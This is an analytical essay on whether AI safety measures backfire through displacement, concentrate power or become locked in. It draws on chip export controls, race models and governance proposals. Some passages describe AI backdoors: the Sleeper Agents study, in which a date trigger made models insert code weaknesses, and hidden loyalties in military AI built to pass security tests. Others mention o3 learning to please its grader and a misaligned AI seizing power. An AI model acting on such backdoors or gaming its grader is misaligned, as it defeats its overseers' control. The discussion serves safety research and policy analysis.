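Displacement is the movement of a risky activity to a place, actor or form that a safety measure does not reach. A developer facing strict rules can train its next model in another country. If one company holds back, its customers, staff and investors may go to a less careful rival. If a filter blocks a user's request, the user can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run, and ask again. A company facing rules on releasing models can keep its best model for its own staff, so that nobody outside the company can examine it.

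### The leakage rate

Economists use the leakage rate to measure the same problem in climate policy. If a carbon price cuts a country's cement emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign cement works emit 40 tonnes more to supply the same customers, the leakage rate is 40 per cent. The carbon price still reduces climate damage, because world emissions fall by 60 tonnes and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

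Risky AI development can become more dangerous when it moves. Suppose a rule stops 100 units of it, and 40 units reappear among developers who take so few precautions that each unit is three times as dangerous. Those 40 units carry as much risk as 120 of the old ones, so total risk rises by 20 units. In general:

net change in risk = R × (L × d − 1)

The rule backfires if d is greater than 1 ÷ L, where L is the leakage rate and d is how dangerous the displaced activity is compared with the activity it replaces. With 40 per cent leakage, the displaced activity has to be more than 2.5 times as dangerous for the rule to backfire. With 10 per cent leakage, it has to be more than ten times as dangerous.

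Carbon policies have usually caused less leakage than economists' models predicted. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies. The models forecast an average leakage rate of 27 per cent, with estimates from −8 to 90 per cent. The rate can be negative because cleaner technology may spread to places the policy doesn't cover. Studies of actual outcomes found no statistically significant leakage through international trade in goods, but they did find that companies shifted investment away from regulated areas. Most of the trade studies cover the early years of the European Union's scheme, when governments gave vulnerable industries free permits, so stricter schemes might cause more leakage.

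Average leakage rates can also hide large differences between countries and industries. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on manufacturing in 49 countries, estimated a median leakage rate of about 3 per cent but an average of 14 per cent. Small open economies and industries such as basic metals had much higher rates. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, gave a rough estimate that trade offset 13 per cent of the emission cuts by cement and steel plants.

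These percentages don't carry over to AI, because a company can copy a model to another country in hours but can't move a steelworks that fast. They do give reason to doubt that everything a rule stops will reappear somewhere else. The most useful finding for AI is probably that leakage falls as coverage widens. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by nearly five percentage points.

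### Chip export controls and China's response

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train AI. The government's main aim is to keep its lead over China, so the controls are only partly a safety measure. But they are the largest test so far of how developers respond when a government cuts off something they need.

Some Chinese companies bought smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, roughly a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Companies also rented computing power in other countries, which the controls generally allowed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's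 supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and attributes most of it to Chinese-made chips and remote access.

Developers also changed how they worked. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often people copied language-model software to modify it. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. These are correlations, and China had promoted open-source software for years before the controls, so the controls may only have strengthened an existing trend.

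Critics conclude that the controls backfired, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they sped up Chinese innovation. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found that those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But these companies could have spent more on research and still made worse chips.

Supporters have better evidence on quantity. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that share had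 fallen over time.

Both accounts can be partly right, because the controls could have left China with much less computing power while making some of its use harder to see. To calculate the leakage rate, a screener would need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Smuggling replaced 22 per cent of the blocked purchases if the controls blocked 3 million H100-equivalents, but 66 per cent if they blocked only 1 million. The screener would also have to judge whether the displaced development was more dangerous. One reason to think so is that developers can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Still, the evidence shows that leakage occurred, but not that overall risk increased.

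In November 2026 the US government tried to close some of the gaps. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or may lose access to future chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that these data centres must identify their end users. The shipping requirement exempts American companies that run data centres in the five countries, so a screener should watch for Chinese customers moving to those companies or to data centres in unlisted countries.

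### Users who switch to open-weight models

Restrictions on a company's best model become much less effective once an open-weight model can do the same things. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months. A filter on those skills may therefore give defenders about half a year before a determined attacker can get similar help elsewhere.

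Assessors can also underestimate what an open-weight model can do if they test only the version its developer released. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions modified by others repeatedly matched or beat the official release on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models.

There is little evidence on how many users switch because of a restriction. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the July attack is only one case. A broader test came when the US government told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the company couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Comparing downloads of rival models before and after that decision would have been a good way to measure displacement.

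A filter isn't necessarily harmful just because criminals switch to another model. It forces a criminal who would have used the strongest model to use a weaker one, which probably makes each attempt less dangerous. The main loss is that the company can no longer see the criminal's requests, report them or close the account. That loss matters more if the filter also drives away many legitimate users, because they then pay for and improve the models that criminals use.

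### Models that stay inside the company

Many safety rules apply when a developer releases a model. This gives the developer a reason to postpone release, especially if the model is already useful for writing code or helping to build its successor. Fewer people can misuse an unreleased model, but it may have access to the company's systems, run without the usual filters and receive no outside testing.

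The attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company that built it. According to thezvi, OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. A rule that required safety tests only before release would not have applied to the attack or the training. But OpenAI had its own reasons to build and test a research model, so the case doesn't show that release rules caused the problem.

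The risk of displacement will grow if companies rely more on private models. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, expects new models to become "private by default" as AI takes over more of AI research. He proposes an industry body that would monitor internal use, report incidents and coordinate delays. A regulator could achieve part of this by requiring the first safety assessment before employees start using a model, rather than before its public release.

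### What one company's restraint achieves

A company that slows down may also let its rivals take the lead. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering in AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, so the companies choose only how to divide the rest between customers and capability research.

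Each company's computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the amount it spends on capability research doubles the speed of progress, and better models make the same research up to ten times as productive. At any moment, the danger of a catastrophe is:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability, k is the danger that each unit of new capability adds, v is how fast capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

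A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each considers only its own loss. Arriving early also improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead over two level rivals raises that chance from 33 to 55 per cent. A company will therefore accept another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

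N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the value of a lead in the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If one rule slowed all three companies equally, none would fall behind the others, and a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the hazard by at least r, or 0.0025.

When the companies race, they spend half of their computing power on capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they spend 0.06 per cent on capability research, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

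These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The length of the race is therefore an assumption, and the 69 months are calculated from it and the other inputs. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent.

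The effect of restraint depends heavily on how many companies join in:

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' response if one company adopts it | Catastrophe risk if one company adopts it | Catastrophe risk if all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one company limits itself alone, risk falls by only 27 to 30 per cent as much as when the same limit binds everyone. Its two rivals also slow down, from 50 per cent, because they gain less from extra speed when one competitor is held back. If they had not reacted to the strictest limit, the risk would be about 61 per cent instead of 57. Leakage in this example is therefore slightly negative, and the restraint achieves little mainly because it doesn't cover the other two companies. With a smaller prize, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

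Slowing down can add to the danger if people learn little from the extra time. A slower company spends more months with dangerous models, so the delay helps only if the added safety knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. Gan shows that the delay doesn't help if the danger per month is the same at every level of capability, none of the danger comes from the advance itself, and safety knowledge depends only on time passed. In the main version of Gan's model, slowing down is also harmful at every research share if safety research produces no knowledge. For example, if the danger stays at 1 per cent a month, an 18-month takeoff carries a 16 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 69-month takeoff carries a 50 per cent chance.

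In Gan's main case, a month of delay produces roughly four times as much benefit from knowledge as harm from exposure. That result depends on an assumed rate of safety learning that nobody has measured. The model also assumes the danger ends with the takeoff period and leaves out foreign rivals, who are central to most arguments about displacement.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more risk. In its model, companies divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas each of Gan's companies has its own. If the number of companies in this model passes a critical level, they race even though they expect building human-level AI to do them more harm than good. A company that stays out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

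The two papers' findings on restraint by one company differ more in emphasis than in substance. UChicago Harris (2026), summarising the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports that rivals should slow down if one company credibly commits to more caution. In Gan's example, rivals also slow down, though not by much, and a company that had merely promised to be careful would gain by breaking its promise. A commitment therefore needs a means of enforcement, such as a contract or a law.

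Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also show how limiting resources could backfire. In their model, giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but with few competitors it can also make the result safer, because companies spend some of the extra resources on safety. In that case, a cap on computing power could leave companies with fewer resources for safety work. With many competitors, the cap would be more likely to help.

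### Would a pause backfire?

Opponents of a pause in frontier development argue that companies would keep buying chips and then advance faster when the pause ended. Chip supply is growing quickly enough to make this a serious concern. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity worldwide was doubling every nine months.

Gan's equations give a rough idea of how much a stockpile of computing power matters. Suppose all three companies stop capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff period but continue safety research. If their computing power also stays frozen, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 per cent, which is one of the targets Gan used to set up the model. If their computing power keeps doubling every six months, the chance falls only to about 52 per cent, and the pause delays the end of the takeoff period by only about five months because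 progress is faster afterwards. The stockpile cancels about a third of the pause's benefit but does not make the pause harmful.

This calculation may be too favourable to a pause, since Gan assumes that an advance is equally dangerous however fast it happens. People who worry about stockpiles often fear that a sudden jump would leave no time to notice problems. A limit on buying or using chips during the pause would reduce that danger.

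The other main objection is that less careful developers would take the lead. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this objection, which it summarises as the belief that if we don't build it, they will. Development that rivals would have done anyway does not count as leakage. If a pause leads them to do extra work equal to 30 per cent of the work it stops, the extra work has to be more than 3.3 times as dangerous per unit for total risk to rise. A screener should count any danger from a rival gaining power by being ahead separately.

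*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. It recommends international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. This answers the claim that racing is the only option, but it doesn't show that rivals would agree to cooperate or honor an agreement.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that companies should stop capability research even without an agreement. He thinks the situation is already so dangerous that continuing is irrational for any frontier developer, and that if one company stopped, others could stop more easily. In Gan's example, when one company nearly stops, everyone's risk falls, but that company gives up much of its chance of the prize. Irving accepts that whether this is worthwhile for the company depends on how high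 the danger is. In August 2026, thezvi did not yet agree with Irving but had become much less sure after the attack on Hugging Face.

Those arguments support a coordinated pause more strongly than a pause by one company, because coordination covers more of the danger and leaves fewer places for development to go. A pause by the most careful company alone could still backfire if its investors and researchers moved to a much less careful one.

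### Measuring and limiting displacement

A screener needs figures from before anyone announces the measure, because companies may move in anticipation. The figures should cover where developers train large models, who rents computing power, how often people download open-weight models, and how much computing power companies use on models they have not released. The screener should look especially closely at investment plans, since investment moved in the carbon studies even where trade did not. These figures may grow even without the measure, so the screener should compare them with similar activity that the measure doesn't affect.

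Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal shipments that companies don't report. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though errors in the records could explain some of it.

To apply the break-even rule, the screener must estimate how dangerous the displaced activity is as well as how much of it moved. One way is to compare how developers on each side of the boundary test their models, guard them against theft and monitor internal use.

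The most direct remedy is a rule that covers more developers. In one carbon-policy model cited by Chen and colleagues, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 to 3 per cent when China joined the European Union's efforts. If a common rule is not possible, a government can require every company selling AI in its market to meet the same standard, wherever it trained the model. Carbon tariffs at the border work similarly. In the models, these tariffs and related subsidies lowered leakage by about nine percentage points but did not eliminate it. A market rule would also not cover AI models that companies use only internally or that people download for free.

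Developers bound by a common rule would still gain from cheating in secret, so the rule needs verification. Current chip controls provide little of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that they do not by themselves let officials confirm how a buyer uses a chip, detect its resale through another country or prevent remote access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks that exporters and officials could introduce quickly. Most rely partly on documents that a dishonest owner could forge, but combining several checks raises a smuggler's costs.

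Gan also considers having every company publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But foreign developers and anyone else outside the agreement could also use the published findings, so publishing them to reduce competition at home could move more risky development abroad.

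## Does the measure concentrate power?

A common rule can stop development from moving to a less careful company, but somebody has to write the rule, decide who meets it and punish those who don't. A safety measure concentrates power if it leaves fewer people able to decide how AI is used, or removes someone who could have stopped those people. This has happened on a smaller scale in climate projects such as the irrigation schemes in Afar, where influential people took most of the benefit. With AI, the worst outcome is that a small group takes over a state and cannot be removed.

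### AI that obeys whoever controls it

In the past, anyone staging a coup needed many helpers, who could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it for cyberattacks, weapons design and political strategy until they were strong enough to seize power. Davidson and colleagues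 think this could happen even in an established democracy.

This forecast depends on AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials. The idea of a hidden loyalty has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a date is a much simpler trigger than loyalty to a person, which the AI would have to act on correctly in situations its maker never foresaw.

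Alignment research adds to the danger because a method that makes AI do what its operator wants works equally well for a usurper. The operator gains control while everyone under the operator's authority bears the risk, and when AI replaces soldiers, they can no longer block an order by refusing it. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, but an AI with faulty judgment might then refuse a legitimate order to shut down. A narrower rule seems better, under which the AI always lets authorised people stop it but never helps with certain acts, such as arresting legislators. Even under this rule, a plotter could switch off the AI systems that guard a parliament.

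### Restricted access to the strongest models

Limiting Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing kept a strong hacking tool from criminals, but it also gave Anthropic and its partners abilities that nobody else had. Organisations outside the programme had to rely on those inside it to find and report flaws, and independent researchers could not examine the model. Two months of restricted access with a published purpose is a mild case compared with a company keeping its best models private for years.

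Forethought, the research group where Davidson and Hadshar work, has suggested ways to limit such a lead. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests making the leading developer sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The developer could also be made to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one, so that rivals never fall more than about a factor of ten behind. The drawback is that thieves could also steal the parameters from buyers' computers.

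### One project instead of several

Some people want to merge the leading Western developers into one project, probably with close government involvement, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They hope that a single project would have no reason to race and would be easier to guard. Forethought found both benefits less certain than they seem.

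A merger would end racing between Western companies, but regulation might restrain them without a merger. Competition also gives them reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. A merger could either ease or worsen racing with China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own developers in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and a government that had promoted the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause.

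A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Forethought thinks a merger would be more likely to stop minor thieves from stealing the models than to stop China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive.

It is clearer that the project would concentrate power. Its leaders would gain control, and so would a government that would otherwise have been a separate centre of power. The rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI, and no Western rival would be left with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. The project could adopt rules to compensate, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But its leaders could later abandon those rules, whereas competing companies sell access because they need the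 money.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends heavily on how likely loss of control is. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent, and doubts that governments can restrain separate companies, could accept most of the analysis and still want the merger. Forethought also thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could be limited to initial training and safety tests, or separate companies could need a central body's approval before training a much stronger model.

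An international AI project would divide control among governments. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss modelling one on Intelsat, a consortium of states that ran communications satellites from 1964. The United States began with a majority of Intelsat's votes and later accepted a smaller share. Partners in an AI project couldn't count on a similar concession, because a country that hosted the first AGI might gain a lead large enough to ignore them. Hadshar and Moorhouse also discuss whether the first developer could become a de facto world government.

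### Emergency powers

A government might want the power to halt a training run or take over a data centre within hours of a warning. Whoever declares the emergency gains control, and the companies and citizens subject to the orders bear the risk of abuse. Courts and legislators have no say until afterwards.

In the United States, emergency powers can last for decades. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by simple majorities in both houses. After a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress had to change the procedure, and the president can now veto a decision to end an emergency. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. That emergency mostly supports sanctions, so its duration isn't evidence that such powers lead to dictatorship.

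The scope of the power matters as much as how long it lasts. An official who can only switch off a data centre has far less power to abuse than one who can take it over and use the AI inside.

### Licences that only large companies can afford

Suppose a licence to train advanced AI costs $50 million a year in tests, security and lawyers. That is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 50 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. The large company gains market share, even if nobody intended that. Customers face higher prices and fewer choices, and the public loses new companies that might have built something safer or exposed an established company's failings.

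Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee, can make this worse. For example, a captured regulator may write rules that keep out new competitors. AI regulators are vulnerable because much of the expertise is inside AI companies. The person who designs a safety test may have worked, or hope to work, for a company that has to pass it.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is a useful comparison because it applied to a digital market that Google and Facebook already led. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17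 per cent. Vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of the year, but the market for advertising vendors was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated.

The rebound doesn't prove that the effect was temporary. Websites' use of vendors had been growing for years, which could mask lasting damage. Regulators also fined nobody in this market until the end of 2020, and websites may have returned to their old habits because they saw no penalties. Johnson and colleagues also found that the concentration came from the websites' choices and did not depend on whether they asked users for consent. Websites may have chosen big vendors because they seemed legally safer. A hospital under a strict AI law might choose the largest supplier for the same reason, even if the law placed no burden on small ones.

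Evidence from the wider American economy is more reassuring. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) measured regulation by counting words such as "must" and "prohibited" in federal rules and matching the rules to industries. New businesses fell from 13.7 per cent of all businesses in 1980 to 11.7 per cent just before the recession of 2008, while regulation increased. But the decline affected both lightly and heavily regulated industries, and the study found no significant link between regulation and the rate of start-ups or job turnover. Some rules may even help newcomers. Restaurant inspections, for example, can make diners more willing to try an unfamiliar place, and a trustworthy safety certificate might make customers more willing to try a small AI developer.

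This result is an average across every kind of federal rule, so it does not rule out harm from licensing. Goldschlag and Tabarrok cite international studies that link rules on starting a business to fewer new companies, and a licence that a company needs before it can train a model is closer to those rules. Other economists have found that American regulation is associated with fewer new firms, and that the link is stronger for small firms. Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

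### The case for fewer developers

Keeping the number of developers small may be exactly what safety requires. If each of n developers has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 5 per cent, the probability is 5 per cent for one developer, 14 per cent for three and 64 per cent for twenty. Inspectors can work full time inside three companies, but no government could provide enough inspectors to do so in three hundred. Three chief executives can also agree on a pause in one meeting and notice if one of them breaks it.

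The argument is even stronger for users. If one person in ten million would use AI to start an epidemic, a model open to a billion people reaches about 100 such people, while one open to a thousand vetted scientists probably reaches none. Police can't watch every home computer, but a large company has an address, assets and employees who might report it.

Nuclear weapons provide some historical support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly favours the five states that tested a weapon before 1967, and nearly every other government accepted that inequality. The treaty helped keep the number low, as did promises of American protection, which left many allies with less need for a bomb of their own.

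These are good reasons to prefer a few developers to many, but weaker reasons to prefer one to a few. In the example, going from twenty developers to three cuts the risk by 50 percentage points. Going from three to one cuts it by only nine more, and removes every rival that could expose or resist the remaining developer. The formula probably also exaggerates the benefit of having fewer developers, because developers that use the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. To limit misuse, a developer can often withhold one dangerous ability, such as designing viruses, and leave the rest of the model open to everyone.

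### Would a human takeover be as bad as an AI takeover?

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a bad human ruler might be worse than AI in charge, though many people who worry about loss of control assume the opposite. He expects the average AI to behave better than the average person. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, he argues, whereas developers reward AI for being helpful and honest and can monitor it far more closely than a society monitors its members.

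The relevant comparison is between an AI that seizes power and a person who does, and both are likely to be worse than average for their kind. If an AI took over, at least part of its training would have failed. Davidson thinks this is stronger evidence about its obedience than about its values, since training it to defer to people could fail while training it to care about them mostly worked. A person who took over would probably be unusually ruthless, and might also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI. Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but concedes that future systems will get more of their training from automated tasks, which reward results rather than kindness.

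Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, raised several objections. They said that training often produces goals developers didn't intend, and that these might have nothing to do with human welfare. They also said that an AI takeover is more likely to end in extinction, because most of what people want involves other people, and even a tyrant wants subjects. As long as people survive, they may one day be free again. One commenter replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed followers, and that a ruler with advanced AI might prefer artificial companions.

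The objection about extinction seems the strongest, because no other outcome is as final. But there is less hope of recovering from a dictatorship than there was under earlier dictators, whose soldiers could change sides. Højmark and colleagues also found that o3 learned to please its grader, which counts against Davidson's optimism about training.

A screener does not need to settle which outcome is worse if the earlier calculation leads to the same verdict either way. The two outcomes can also occur together, because a plotter who relies on AI to take over a state gives a misaligned AI a chance to keep the power for itself.

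### Who controls Anthropic

Investors may press an AI company to put profit ahead of safety, and Anthropic has designed its ownership to resist that pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes two special shares with no claim on profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters.

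*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have been in the holding company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. In October the trust had four trustees and one empty seat, so 11 people, the founders and trustees, held most of the formal control.

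The founders and the trust can check one another to some extent. They choose different directors, and if most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows the split in the public vote. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that the trustees choose their own successors and that the trust agreement is not public. Before the share sale, the trust also lost its majority on the board when one seat was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

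None of this is evidence that anyone has misused the arrangement, and ordinary investors might well be less careful with dangerous technology. But if the founders and trustees both became careless, outside shareholders could not replace them. Only governments, customers and the company's own staff would have much influence.

### Checks to require

A screener can ask that the measure's text separate powers. The body that licenses AI developers should not run its own AI project, and the official who declares an emergency should not decide when it ends. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A secret loyalty in one supplier's models would then not extend to the whole army.

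Outside access means people who don't depend on the controller can test the models, including for hidden loyalties, and read the records of how insiders use them. Legislatures and courts also need AI comparable to the executive's, or they will struggle to check the executive.

The most dangerous uses should require agreement from several authorised users. Suppose each of five officials has an independent 5 per cent chance of being willing to abuse a system. If any one of them can use it alone, the chance of abuse is about 23 per cent. If three have to agree, it is about 0.1 per cent. Most of that protection is lost if one president appoints all five for their loyalty, so the screener should look at who appoints the officials as well as how many there are.

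A company or researcher who is refused a licence or access should get written reasons and an appeal to someone independent. The appeal should be decided within weeks, because after a year the model may be obsolete. An emergency order to stop a training run can stay in force during the appeal, since a short delay usually does less harm than a dangerous run.

Finally, any special power should expire on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to extend it. National emergencies declared in the United States lapse after a year, but the president can renew them without asking Congress.

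## Is the measure hard to reverse, or does it crowd out better ones?

An expiry date is useful even if nobody abuses a measure, because AI can change so much that the measure no longer fits. Lock-in makes an outdated measure hard to reverse. A measure can also use up money, staff or political attention that would have reduced risk more if spent elsewhere. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of those resources.

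### How a commitment becomes hard to reverse

Sunk costs are money that has been spent and can't be recovered. They shouldn't affect decisions about the future, but people often keep a poor project going to avoid admitting waste. Suppose a regulator spent $30 million on a safety test that new models can recognise, and a better test would cost $10 million. The $30 million already spent is no reason to keep the old test. Magnan and colleagues cite researchers who consider this sunk-cost effect a major reason past societies collapsed. Keeping an old investment can also be sensible, as with Santa Barbara's desalination plant, which proved useful decades later.

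Institutions add to lock-in because an agency hires and trains people for the rule it has. Interest groups also form around the rule. Auditors who sell a required test will want to keep it, and a large company may too if it has already paid to comply and its smaller rivals have not.

Legal definitions can outlast the laws that introduced them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same threshold. California may have had its own reasons. Still, once several laws and contracts refer to a threshold, many people have to act to change it.

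These pressures can reinforce one another. Communities in Charente-Maritime, on the French Atlantic coast, have built dykes since the 1950s, and authorities raised some of them after a storm in 2010. Magnan and colleagues use the case to illustrate a repeating levee effect, in which each new defence leads to a stronger one, but they don't measure how much construction the dykes caused.

### Hallegatte's six principles

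The economist Stéphane Hallegatte argued in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) that planners should stop designing for one forecast and instead choose measures that work reasonably well in many possible climates. Magnan and colleagues list six principles from this work. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how well each one transfers to AI.

| Principle | Climate example | Does it transfer to AI? |
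|---|---|---|
| Choose measures that help whatever happens ("no-regret") | Repairing leaks in water pipes | Yes. A hospital that can work offline is safer in any computer failure |
| Prefer reversible measures | Limiting building on low-lying coasts | Mostly. It suits rules about testing, but not promises that rivals have to trust |
| Add cheap safety margins | Larger drains | Partly. Extra isolation around a dangerous test is cheap, but nobody knows how big a jump in ability to allow for |
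| Use "soft" measures such as institutions and finance | Insurance and early warnings | Partly. Incident drills are easy to change, but laws and agencies may not be |
| Shorten the period a decision covers | Planting trees that mature sooner | Partly. A safety approval can expire after six months, but a treaty needs longer |
| Consider conflicts and synergies with other measures | Checking whether an adaptation raises emissions | Yes. A filter against cyberattacks, for example, can also block defenders |

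Magnan and colleagues dispute the principle of favoring decisions with shorter time horizons, because it could encourage people to ignore harm that appears later. They also note that soft measures, which don't involve building anything, can still be maladaptive in many ways.

Safety margins make most sense when a mistake in one direction does more harm than a mistake in the other. Hallegatte (2010) gives the example of Paris choosing how to adapt its buildings before better climate information arrives in 2025. Preparing for too little warming may leave the city with discomfort, high energy bills and expensive renovation, while preparing for too much mainly wastes the extra money spent.

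Preferring reversible measures doesn't justify waiting for certainty. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI regulation with pandemic lockdowns, which work best early, when officials know least. If the number of companies using a faulty AI agent doubles every month, a regulator who waits six months has 64 times as many to deal with. The comparison applies only to dangers that spread this way. For those, a rough rule that officials can withdraw is probably better than a precise one that arrives too late.

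### Commitments that work only if they bind

Some safety measures, such as an agreement between rivals to slow down, depend on being hard to reverse. An inspector whose powers a minister can withdraw at any time will also struggle to get cooperation.

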